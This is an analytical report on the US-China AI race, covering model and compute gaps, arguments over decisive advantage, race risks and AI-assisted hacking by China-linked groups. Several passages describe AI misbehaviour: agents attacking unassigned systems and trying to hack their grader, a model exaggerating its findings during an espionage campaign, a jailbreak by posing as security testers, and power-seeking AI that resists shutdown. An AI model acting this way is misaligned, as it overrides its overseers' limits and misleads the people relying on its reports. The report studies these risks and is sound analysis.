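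A modest secret programme would be much harder to rule out. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 of Huawei's newest chips could complete a training run as large as that of Kimi K3, China's leading model in mid-2026, in about 49 days. Such a cluster would have about a third of the computing power of a single Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. The final run may use a fifth or less of the compute a new model needs, so the programme would have to keep the chips busy for many months, but it could do so in a data centre that looked ordinary from above. Kuiken's warning that intelligence agencies might notice too late is therefore reasonable, even though nobody has produced evidence that such a programme exists.

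### How far behind Chinese models are

Analysts usually measure the gap in time. They take the best Chinese model's score on a test, find the first American model that scored as well, and count the days between the two releases. Most analysts compare open-weight models with closed ones instead, which is a fair substitute because the best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American.

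Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) makes the comparison for general ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* has one index for general ability and another for cyber, meaning skill at hacking. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own hacking tests for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

| Source | Date | Ability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
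| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Reasoning about flat-pack furniture | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General | 93 days |

The general gap has stayed at about three months for over a year, so Chinese developers must be improving about as fast as the leader. They are also well ahead of American developers of open-weight models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on Raschka's measure.

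Anthropic estimated in 2025 that DeepSeek's R1 had cut the US lead from 18 months to six. In May 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities. Ten weeks later, the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 (Axios, *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, 2026). K3 ranked third, behind only models from Anthropic and OpenAI, on the Intelligence Index, a widely used composite of general benchmarks from the company Artificial Analysis.

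Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thought Moonshot's K3 had cut the gap from 6–9 months to perhaps 3–5. He contrasted it with R1, whose developer, DeepSeek, had adopted reasoning before many American companies did. Moonshot instead applied known methods well and at a larger scale, which suggests that K3 was less of a one-off.

### Why the estimates differ

Estimates of the gap differ partly because they measure different abilities. A country can be three months behind overall but seven months behind in hacking. The hacking figure is the relevant one for a policymaker worried about attacks on power grids.

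The tests also differ in how easily developers can prepare for them. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with secret ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, and companies trying to catch up have a strong reason to want good public scores.

The rank of Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, depended heavily on the test. When it appeared on 23 October 2026, it scored 55 on the Intelligence Index, behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58, as Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. But it came thirteenth on Agent Arena, though still first among open-weight models, according to Wen Zhou's (2026) report for the Chinese technology site IT Home. Agent Arena ranks models on people's real work with AI agents, counting users'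 thanks, complaints and corrections as well as failed commands. The ranking used more than 17,500 sessions, so chance is unlikely to explain the lower placement. Lambert has also observed that closed models tend to be more robust and more useful than open ones with similar scores, according to 4o4-ai's summary of his predictions.

The size of the gap also depends on when it is measured. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported that by 4 December K3.1 Pro trailed the top closed models by 11 or 12 points on the same index. It had been three points behind six weeks earlier. American companies had probably released better models in the meantime, though changes to the index may also have contributed. Someone can therefore make China look close by quoting a figure from the week of a Chinese release, or far behind by quoting one from after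 the next American release.

Hacking scores may soon become less reliable. Before publishing K3.1 Pro's weights, Moonshot deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws (Maier 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Tests of the public version will therefore understate what the company can build. This did not affect Epoch's figure of six to seven months, which came out a week before K3.1 Pro and is based on a Zhipu model, GLM-5.3.

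All these estimates leave out the models that companies keep to themselves. The leading American developers have stronger models than the ones they sell and can use these stronger models for their own research. The real gap is the public gap, plus the time American companies hold their models back, minus the time Chinese companies do. If the public gap is three months, American companies wait five months before a release and Chinese companies wait one, the real gap is seven months.

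Nobody outside the companies knows how long they wait to release a model after they finish training it. Moonshot needs customers and investors, which gives it good reason to keep its wait short. Officials in Washington could learn much more about the American companies' waits by asking them when they finished training each model.

### The compute gap

China is much further behind in chips than in models. Analysts compare different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents. They divide a chip's peak operations per second by that of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* and Epoch both use this method.

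Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of China's largest AI data centres. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates its capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, based on satellite images, company statements and the supply of Huawei chips. Epoch's researchers used details such as the blur of cooling fans and the cars parked outside to judge whether each building was running. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), also from Epoch, estimates that Horinger has about 7% of the capacity of the largest American site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

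Huawei's chip output is even further behind. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia to make 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much faster. Measured in H100-equivalents, Huawei would make 880,000 and Nvidia 23 million, which puts Huawei's output at less than 4% of Nvidia's.

Huawei's main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip quickly enough to keep it from sitting idle. Many of its 2026 chips depend on foreign memory that it stockpiled or smuggled in. With Chinese-made memory alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028.

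Neither comparison gives a national total. Horinger is one site, and its share of Chinese compute may be quite different from Colossus 2's share of American compute. Nvidia sells chips worldwide, and China doesn't depend on Huawei alone. According to figures Chan cites, Chinese companies supplied 41% of China's AI chip market in 2025, and Huawei made about half of those sales. Other suppliers, including Nvidia, therefore had roughly four-fifths of the market.

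Chinese companies can also rent American chips in foreign data centres, so a true total of China's computing power would have to include what they rent. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* explains that no rule limits how much a customer may rent and that cloud companies don't publish the amount.

### Converting the compute gap into months

A shortage of compute matters less when better methods let developers do more with the same amount. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer can match last year's model with about a sixth of the compute.

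Suppose that China has one-fourteenth of America's compute and that new methods reach both countries at once. China can match today's best American model after t years, where

6^t = 14

t = ln 14 / ln 6 ≈ 1.5

so it should be about 18 months behind. The same formula gives the lag for other shortages:

| American compute as a multiple of Chinese compute | Expected lag |
|---|---|
| 1.6 | 3 months |
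| 2.8 | 7 months |
| 14 | 18 months |
| 25 | 22 months |

Raschka measured a lag of about three months, which would fit a compute shortage of only 1.6-fold. Even the hacking figures imply a shortage of less than threefold. So either the simple calculation is wrong, or it leaves out some of China's advantages.

This estimate ignores growth in the chip supply. If both countries also double their compute every year, China gains on today's American position by a factor of 12 a year, and the expected lag drops to about 13 months, which is still four times the measured lag.

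A more serious problem is that no developer devotes a country's whole supply of chips, or even one giant site, to a single model, because companies also need chips for experiments and for serving customers. The lag depends on the compute that goes into each country's best model, and China needs surprisingly little for its own. Cunningham estimates that K3's main training run took about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, though he had to guess how much text Moonshot used. If he is right, Horinger could easily have handled the run.

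K3 needs so little computing power because it is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a small share of its parameters for each token, or fragment of text. K3 uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion. Meituan's LongCat 2.0 works the same way. Training compute is roughly six times the number of active parameters times the number of tokens. LongCat has about 48 billion active parameters and was trained on 35 trillion tokens, so it needed about 10²⁵ operations. It would have needed 33 times as many if all 1.6 trillion of its parameters had been active. Chan thinks efficiency is more central to research in China than in the United States, largely out of necessity. But American companies can copy whatever their Chinese rivals publish, so this advantage may not last.

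Chinese developers also have better chips than the ones Huawei makes. Cunningham judges that a Huawei chip does only about a tenth to an eighth as much training work as Nvidia's GB300. Heаlso judges that DeepSeek and Moonshot still seem to save their Nvidia chips for their most important runs. Chan lists smuggling and rented foreign compute among the reasons Chinese companies have stayed close to American ones.

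Chinese companies have also learned from American models by training their own on the outputs, a method called distillation, but Chan and Brookings both consider this only a partial explanation of China's progress. They point to original work in Chinese technical papers that American researchers recognise as real advances. A follower also saves compute by skipping experiments that the leader has already shown don't work.

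The rest of the discrepancy may not be real. If public benchmarks overstate how good Chinese models are and American companies are holding back their best models, the true lag could be closer to a year than to three months, and the compute shortage would explain most of it.

Nobody has worked out how much each of these causes contributes. Better enforcement could lengthen the American lead if Chinese developers keep up mainly with smuggled chips, rented compute and copied outputs. It will achieve much less if they keep up mainly by using their own chips well. In that case, Washington should plan on Chinese developers matching most publicly released American models within a few months.

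## Judging whether being first to AGI would be decisive

A lead of a few months in AI could be worth far more than the extra sales it would bring in most industries, if the first country to build AGI can use it to dominate the rest. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent talks as if it can. In June 2026 he called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI, as Seth (2026) reported in *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*. By September he was saying that if China pulled away on AI, "then nothing else would matter", according to *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026).

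If Bessent is right, the United States should accept large costs and risks to stay ahead. Otherwise, it could take those risks for a useful but short-lived advantage.

### The case for racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reject racing but first reconstruct the case for it from four premises:

1. Developers can build AGI soon.
2. A country that controls AGI while its competitors don't gains a decisive strategic advantage.
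3. Every other country's security and prosperity depend on who holds that advantage.
4. A rival is already racing to AGI, or probably will.

By their definition, a country is racing when its AI policy aims mainly to reach AGI before anyone else. Such a country avoids anything that would slow its own developers and tries to slow everyone else's.

The argument works only if all four premises hold. Someone who is 80% sure of each and treats them as independent should be only 41% sure that all four are true. Supporters can fairly reply that a 41% chance of permanent subordination would still justify a great deal.

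Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the boldest case for this view in a 2024 series of essays that reportedly influenced Washington policy circles. He expected superintelligence to bring "a decisive economic and military advantage" and wrote that "the free world's very survival will be at stake" in the race to AGI.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) rejects the word "race" because it suggests a finish line. The paper describes two possible futures. In one, Washington stops chip smuggling, closes off foreign data centres to Chinese developers and prevents them from distilling American models. American models are then 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028. In the other, Washington does too little. Chinese models stay a few months behind, but China gains the advantage by putting them to use faster.

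Anthropic gives two main reasons to care which future comes about. The first is that authoritarian rule has always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and powerful AI could do that work instead. The second is that new AI abilities can reach the battlefield within weeks. Anthropic's example is its own Claude Mythos Preview, which can find software flaws and combine them into an attack without human help. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Communist Party would have had first use of it.

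Neither reason requires a decisive strategic advantage. Anthropic needs to show only that a long lead is very useful, which is much easier to defend than Aschenbrenner's claim. This weaker claim also justifies less, since a country shouldn't risk catastrophe for a lead that is merely very useful. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, because it is asking for tougher action against foreign competitors that copy its models.

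Anthropic's chief executive now accepts only half of the racing policy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that developers must slow down, but that democracies can slow only by as much as their lead over projects linked to the Communist Party. Otherwise, he warns, those projects would "be in a position to militarily dominate democracies", for example with drones (quoted in Bauschard, 2026, *The Race to What?*). He rejects a pause for the same reason in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

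### How a short lead could become a long one

The case for a decisive advantage depends heavily on an intelligence explosion. Researchers improve AI by thinking of changes, writing code and running experiments. An AI that did this work well could help build a better successor, which could build the next model even faster.

If the first AI-built generation takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the leader would finish five generations in just over 23 months, instead of 60 at a steady pace. A rival on the same schedule but six months later would have finished only one generation by then, whereas at a steady pace it would be half a generation behind.

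The halving is an assumption that could easily be wrong. If improvements get harder to find as fast as AI gets better at finding them, each generation still takes 12 months and there is no intelligence explosion.

Multiplying the lead by the speed of research, relative to today's, gives the months of ordinary progress that separate the two countries:

| Lead in calendar time | Research 1.5 times faster | 5 times faster | 10 times faster |
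|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4.5 months | 15 months | 30 months |
| 4 months | 6 months | 20 months | 40 months |
| 6 months | 9 months | 30 months | 60 months |
| 12 months | 18 months | 60 months | 120 months |
| 24 months | 36 months | 120 months | 240 months |

Many experts consider the largest of these speeds plausible. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts that Rendall and colleagues cite, more than half of the participants gave at least even odds that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

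A faster pace doesn't delay the follower, however. If the leader is six months ahead and research runs at five times the normal speed, the follower still reaches every milestone six months after the leader. During the fast period, that gap equals 30 months of normal progress. If the leader's research then slows to its old pace because chips or ideas run short, the follower goes through its own fast period and six months later is again only six months of normal progress behind. So the leader's larger advantage is temporary, and the leader has to use it while it lasts or find a way to stop the follower from speeding up too.

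### How fast research is likely to go

The most important new evidence of 2026 is that AI is doing a growing share of AI research. Amodei says in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI now writes most of the code at major AI companies. In September he wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI. He used this to argue for slowing his own company down, so it is hard to dismiss as a sales pitch.

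This evidence strengthens the premise that AGI is feasible soon. Writing about the AGI race in 2025, political scientist Sarah Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, which now looks too long. The evidence also makes a decisive advantage more plausible, because it shows that the first step of an intelligence explosion is possible.

AI could write most of the code without making research anywhere near five times faster. If half of a project's time goes on coding and half on waiting for experiments to run, an AI that codes instantly only doubles the pace. To make research five times faster, AI would have to instantly do work that now takes up four-fifths of the time, while a third of the time would be enough for a 1.5-times speedup.

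Most of the waiting is for chips. Anthropic describes the search for better algorithms as compute-intensive, but draws the opposite lesson, that more compute brings better algorithms and then a durable lead. Both points can be true, because a shortage of chips would slow an intelligence explosion for everyone, but most for the country with the fewest chips. Anthropic cites an estimate that if America tightened its controls, it could have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI industry.

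Arbel and Tokson argue that ideas protect a lead much less than chips do, citing the four months between the releases of OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1. Copying is also easier than discovery. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point to diminishing returns, which make each advance at the frontier harder than the step a follower must take to catch up.

Two things weaken the lesson of o1 and R1. First, if progress sped up fivefold, a four-month delay in copying would leave the follower behind by 20 months of progress at the ordinary pace. Second, o1 was a public product, so rivals could see what it could do. They would learn far less about a company's best model if the company used it only for its own research, and they would have to steal it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that today's security wouldn't stop a determined state from doing so. But a country short of chips could run fewer copies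 of a stolen model.

Forecasts of when the window will close deserve some suspicion. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, from ChinAI, a newsletter on Chinese AI, challenges the assumption that everything important will happen in the two years before transformative AI arrives. It also notes that Amodei published a version of the two-scenarios argument in January 2025. He had also written in 2024 that AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields might come "as early as 2026". That was the early end of his range, and progress in 2026 has made it look more plausible. But policymakers who hear every year that the window is closing should ask what evidence would show that it had closed.

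### Whether a long lead would be decisive

Even a very long lead might not let one country dominate a rival with nuclear weapons. The political scientist James Fearon argues this in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection commissioned by RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. North Korea has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion, and extra economic growth from AGI wouldn't change that.

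To dominate China, the United States would need to destroy China's nuclear weapons before China could fire them, or stop nearly all of them from reaching their targets. Fearon thinks AGI is unlikely to make either possible.

A disarming strike would have to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and buried warheads at almost the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse them together. Even if 1,000 independent steps each had a 99.9% chance of working, they would all work only 37% of the time. The defender can make the strike harder still by using decoys, moving submarines to inland lakes, or choosing the submarines' positions at random, which no intelligence can predict without more information.

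Missile defence faces a similar problem. An attacker can add missiles and decoys, or avoid the defences by smuggling bombs into the country. Russia has already developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, apparently in part because it feared American missile defences.

One reply is that people can't know what a superintelligence would find easy. Rendall and colleagues suggest that we may be like gorillas trying to work out how humans could defeat them. Fearon has a good answer. If we assume AI could have any power consistent with the laws of physics, including control over people's minds, no policy offers protection. Racing for such a power would also make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with it.

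The more powerful the AI, the less likely the winning government would be to control it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make the same point about the intelligence explosion. A country gains a decisive advantage only if its people remain in charge of the AI, and very fast progress makes that less likely.

A better reply to Fearon is that his countermeasures might come too late if research were running ten times faster. He grants that a country might briefly be able to break into its rival's military networks while keeping its own secure. Countermeasures such as cutting nuclear command systems off from outside networks more thoroughly would take time to put in place. This delay should worry China more than the United States, because China has far fewer warheads.

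Fearon's argument also allows that a country could suffer a serious defeat without being dominated. He suggests that better targeting could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. The United States therefore has good reason not to fall far behind, even if nobody can win outright. But Washington can guard against such a defeat by dispersing its forces and adopting new models quickly, whether or not it reaches AGI first.

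### Factories, energy and the next move

To win most wars, a country has to turn ideas into equipment. Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on AI and education, objects that Amodei never explains how a better model would lead to military dominance. Drones need minerals, factories, energy and trained units. Fearon adds that even a brilliant design for a drone swarm would still depend on thousands of decisions about production and use, made by people who disagree and have different information.

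These bottlenecks would help China more than the United States, since China has cheap energy and a huge manufacturing base. Even if China were a year behind in models, it might still build more drones than the United States.

Robots could eventually remove the bottlenecks by building more factories and more robots. At least at first, that loop would run only as fast as construction and mining, so a rival would have longer to respond than with a software-only loop.

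Hacking is the main exception, because a cyberattack doesn't require manufacturing. Anthropic's claim that new abilities are put to use in weeks is most convincing here. But damage to computer systems is often temporary. Fearon expects that a cyberattack on nuclear command networks would have a lasting effect only if bombing or the overthrow of the government quickly followed.

Whether being first to AGI would be decisive also depends on what the winner would do with its lead. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949. It neither prevented the Soviet Union from building a bomb nor forced it out of Eastern Europe, because either would probably have meant another war. While its lead lasted, a country with AGI would face a similar choice between stopping others from building AGI and letting them build it.

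Aschenbrenner proposed that Washington use its strength to set up an international safety regime. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes China wouldn't attack first, and that the United States could then either intimidate Beijing or disarm China and overthrow its government with acceptable losses. Few American officials who talk about winning have said which of these they mean. Without such a plan, being first gives the United States valuable but temporary wealth and influence.

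### Whose advantage, and whose race

The easiest premise to accept is that it matters who holds a decisive advantage. China's government already uses AI to censor speech and to surveil ethnic minorities in Xinjiang, and there is little reason to think it would become less repressive if nobody could restrain it.

American control wouldn't be safe by default either. Rendall and colleagues point out that a monopoly on superintelligence could also empower a dictator inside the United States. Elections and courts work partly because a president needs the cooperation of many people, and an obedient AI workforce would remove much of that need. This doesn't make the two governments equivalent, but it does mean that an American victory would need strong legal limits on who could command the winning system, and a country in a hurry is less likely to write them.

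The premise that a rival is racing has the weakest support. There is still no public evidence of a Chinese crash programme to build AGI, although some Chinese companies now want AI to improve itself. Washington isn't racing consistently either. Rendall and colleagues note that a government determined to reach AGI first wouldn't have let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China.

The premise also covers rivals that *will* race, and here American policy can make it true. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum show why this matters with a set of payoffs for one country. They begin with the view of people who favour racing, then add the risks of a race, and finally allow for doubts about decisive advantage:

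| What happens | Racers' view | With the risks of a race | With doubts about decisive advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither country races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Only this country races | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude from the last column that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but this is true only if "dominant" means strictly dominant. Racing still does as well as restraint if the rival holds back (3 against 3) and better if the rival races (1 against 0). A government that thought it had no influence over China would lose nothing by racing.

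So their argument depends on whether US restraint would influence China. Suppose that China will certainly race if the United States does. Racing is then worth 1 to the United States, while restraint is worth 3 times the probability that China also holds back. Restraint is the better choice if that probability is above one in three. The numbers are only illustrative, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask readers to rely only on their order. They also leave open that human extinction might be much worse than a rival's victory, in which case the payoff when both race could be negative. Restraint would then be better if China raced and no worse if it didn't.

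### Three risks of a race

According to Rendall and colleagues, a race could leave the United States worse off if the country loses, provokes a war or loses control of the AI.

The risk of losing is the least convincing of the three arguments against racing, because a country that doesn't race can also fall behind. The argument is stronger if American racing persuades Beijing to start racing, because a Chinese government that gave its developers the country's best chips and a single goal would be a much more dangerous competitor than today's separate companies.

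Fear of losing the race could lead to war, since governments have sometimes started wars to stop a rival from gaining decisive power. Rendall and colleagues doubt that either country would attack a nuclear-armed opponent over a technology that still sounds like science fiction to many leaders, but they think the danger would rise sharply if one side could see the other's AI improving itself. The risk depends more on what leaders believe AGI can do than on what it can actually do. Fearon may be right that nuclear deterrence would survive AGI, but a Chinese leader who has heard American officials say that only reaching AGI first matters might attack without waiting to see whether deterrence holds.

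The AI race differs from earlier arms races because humans could lose control of the technology. Developers train AI systems by rewarding behaviour they like, without knowing exactly what goals the systems acquire. A system with the wrong goals would have reason to seek power and avoid being switched off, since both help with almost any goal. In the 2023 survey, 40% of researchers thought there was at least a 50% chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

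Racing makes this worse by leaving less time for research. If a race doubles the speed of development, researchers get half as long to study each generation before a more capable one replaces it. Tests also become much less useful, because finding that a model is dangerous helps only if somebody can stop its release, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue.

Competition was already shortening safety work in 2025. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, says companies that had sometimes held back a new model for many months were giving outside testers a few days or weeks. He accepts that better testing methods explain part of the change. Most of the competitive pressure came from other American companies, so beating China wouldn't remove it.

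Events in 2026 strengthened the case for taking this risk seriously. Amodei describes an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked systems that nobody had told them to attack, including some at the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to hack the program that was grading them. The damage was small, but he fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over much of the internet. His forecast is uncertain, but the incident shows that a leading developer can lose control of its own agents during ordinary work.

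### The case that speed adds stability

In her essay for the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Kreps disputes the usual view that a faster race is more dangerous. She argues that governments are most likely to start a war by mistake while they know that powerful AI is coming but can't tell how close the other side is. The faster they get through this period, the fewer chances they have to misjudge each other. Once AGI arrives, it could help leaders predict how a rival would interpret a blockade or new sanctions, and so prevent the misunderstandings that start many crises.

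She compares the present with the years from 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty between Washington and Moscow contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. The example partly undercuts her argument, because the uncertainty continued after the technology arrived. Both countries had tested hydrogen bombs by the mid-1950s, yet the Cuban missile crisis came in 1962. Leaders later reduced the uncertainty with satellites, a hotline and treaties.

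Kreps also assumes that governments and companies can tell roughly how advanced their rivals' AI is, for instance from published tests and the size of training runs. She admits that each side would be tempted to hide its progress while the other was open. A race strengthens that temptation. Her argument is therefore a good reason to share information about AI progress but a weak reason to speed up that progress.

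### Using a lead to slow down

The best argument for staying ahead is that a lead would give the United States more room to reduce the risk of losing control of AI. Aschenbrenner wrote that the country could "cash in" part of a healthy lead for extra safety work when AI became most dangerous. Anthropic argues that companies and governments will cut fewer corners if China isn't close behind. This reasoning holds even if AGI gives nobody a decisive advantage.

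An intelligence explosion would give the leading country less time to pause for safety work than its lead in ability suggests. A six-month lead might amount to 30 months of progress at the ordinary pace, but the country could still pause for only six months before its rival caught up. Those six months could be enough if AI also made safety research five times faster. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that some of the work is political, such as passing laws or negotiating with Beijing, and that better models do little to speed it up.

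The leader must also be willing to use its lead to slow down for safety. Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that the Trump administration had shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people intended. That judgment may already be somewhat too harsh, since Amodei credits the White House with setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and with an accord that encourages companies to let outside evaluators work inside them. However, neither measure commits anyone to stop developing AI.

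People who want to slow down disagree mainly about how much time is enough. Amodei thinks an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk. The measured US lead is much shorter, but it might be long enough if Washington extended it to the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks making the risk very small would take many years, which no realistic American lead could provide.

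Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to reach a deal with China. If the talks failed and Beijing seemed determined to race, even he would want development to resume, but only as slowly as the United States could go without losing.

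## Assessing AI-enabled hacking and the theft of American models

Hackers linked to the Chinese state have been breaking into American networks for years, and Anthropic says Chinese companies copied American AI models on a huge scale in 2026. China doesn't need AGI to do either. Both threats are serious, but they are easy to exaggerate by counting attempts as successes or by crediting AI with the work of ordinary hackers.

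### What Chinese hackers did before AI agents

The most dangerous Chinese hacking operation on record began without much help from AI. A group known as Volt Typhoon breaks into the networks of American utilities and stays there. The main official warning is *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024), which the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued with the National Security Agency and the FBI. The agencies judged that the hackers were preparing to disrupt or destroy infrastructure if a major crisis or war broke out between the United States and China. Most of the confirmed victims were in communications, energy, transport and water, according to a passage quoted in Spry Squared's *CISA Alert* (2024).

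Another group, Salt Typhoon, broke into major phone companies to spy, and targeted the calls of senior American officials, including Donald Trump. Defense One (2025) reported that the FBI had notified at least 600 organisations that the group was interested in their systems. An FBI official put the number of known victims at 200 or more American companies, according to Enterprise Security Tech (2025), so counting all 600 as victims may overstate the damage threefold.

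Spying on phone calls does serious harm, but most large governments do it to each other. Access to a water plant has little intelligence value and is mainly useful for sabotage. If the United States and China fought over Taiwan, Beijing could use such access to hurt American civilians and slow troop movements.

Removing these hackers is difficult. In August 2026 federal authorities disrupted a years-long Chinese-backed campaign run through hijacked internet-connected devices (Jones, 2026, *Federal authorities disrupt China-backed hacking operation targeting US critical infrastructure*). Two months later researchers found that Volt Typhoon had built a new network after an earlier American crackdown. Kapko (2026, *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network*) reports that the group keeps changing the hijacked devices it hides behind and has used them to enter hundreds of infrastructure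 networks. Unnamed sources cited by DiMolfetta (2026, *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown*) say the victims include Energy Department facilities.

Both groups were active before AI agents could carry out a break-in. Neither tighter chip controls nor a longer American lead in AI would have stopped them.

### An espionage campaign run mostly by AI

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected hackers using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into organisations in several countries. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers went after about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They got Claude to help by pretending to work for security firms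 testing their clients' defences.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as starting an attack or choosing which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and its human supervisor spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. At ten minutes of review for every four hours of Claude's work, one person could in principle supervise 24 break-ins at once. Spy agencies have long been short of skilled hackers, so saving labour could matter more than any new technique.

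Only a handful of the attempted break-ins succeeded. The 80 to 90% figure measures Claude's share of the work, not its quality. Claude often exaggerated its results, reporting passwords that didn't work and presenting public information as important discoveries, so the hackers had to check its claims. They also relied mostly on standard security tools that anyone can get.

Some analysts doubted parts of this account. According to the Express Tribune, they complained that Anthropic had not released the technical traces other security firms would need to look for the same activity in their own data. Without them, outsiders cannot verify the attribution to China themselves. Other experts thought the case showed AI strengthening existing hackers rather than acting alone. Anthropic's own description of the human approvals supports that view.

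Anthropic also had a commercial interest, since its report ends by recommending AI for cyber defence. However, a company gains little from admitting that spies used its product against governments, and Anthropic disclosed the failures along with the successes. The basic facts are probably right, but the attribution is less certain.

### Students and a free tool

A year later the method had spread well beyond one group. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group of Chinese-speaking hackers, probably based in Changsha, who targeted about 50 organisations. Two of the hackers were undergraduates. The report details three successful attacks, against an education company, a retailer and a government agency in South-East Asia. The group's AI agents also searched security products around the clock for unknown flaws, and one search found more than a dozen possible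 flaws in a month.

Anthropic did not attribute this group to the Chinese state, and the evidence is mixed. The hackers collected American military publications and other material that matched the interests of Chinese intelligence. But they did hands-on hacking only against victims inside China, which would be odd for a state spy unit. Anthropic concludes that investigators can no longer use an attack's sophistication to infer who was behind it. This raises the risk that Washington will blame Beijing for an attack carried out by a few students.

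The most recent case involves Artex, a free AI tool that a Chinese engineer released in the summer of 2026 to help organisations test their own security. On 4 December the New York Times reported that hackers linked to China were suspected of using it against American agencies. The hackers allegedly entered the FBI's national crime database, networks at the Department of Agriculture and an intelligence-analysis system used by the CIA (Faisal, 2026, *China-Linked Hackers Used AI to Breach CIA and FBI Systems, NYT Reports*).

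Officials were "quite confident" that hackers affiliated with China had broken into the system used by the CIA, but said only that the hackers had probably used Artex, according to Inquisitr's *China-linked hackers likely used AI tool Artex to breach CIA and FBI* (2026). The system was unclassified, although The Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches* circulated on social media under a headline about "classified" systems. Nobody has said publicly what the hackers took, or whether they would have failed without AI.

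### What changed in April 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, according to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*. Anthropic withheld it from the public and set up Project Glasswing to give selected organisations access so they could fix their own software first. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* urged policymakers to treat the model, and the trend behind it, as a national security risk.

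AISI's independent test, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, reports a significant improvement in multi-step simulated attacks. These resemble a real break-in more closely than isolated puzzles do.

Sceptics suspected Anthropic of hyping Mythos’ cyber capabilities, so in June Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence. Its review, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), separates two things an attacker needs to do, finding a flaw in software and writing an exploit for it.

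The improvement in writing exploits was large. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test this skill, and found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, though the 90% range is wide, at three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

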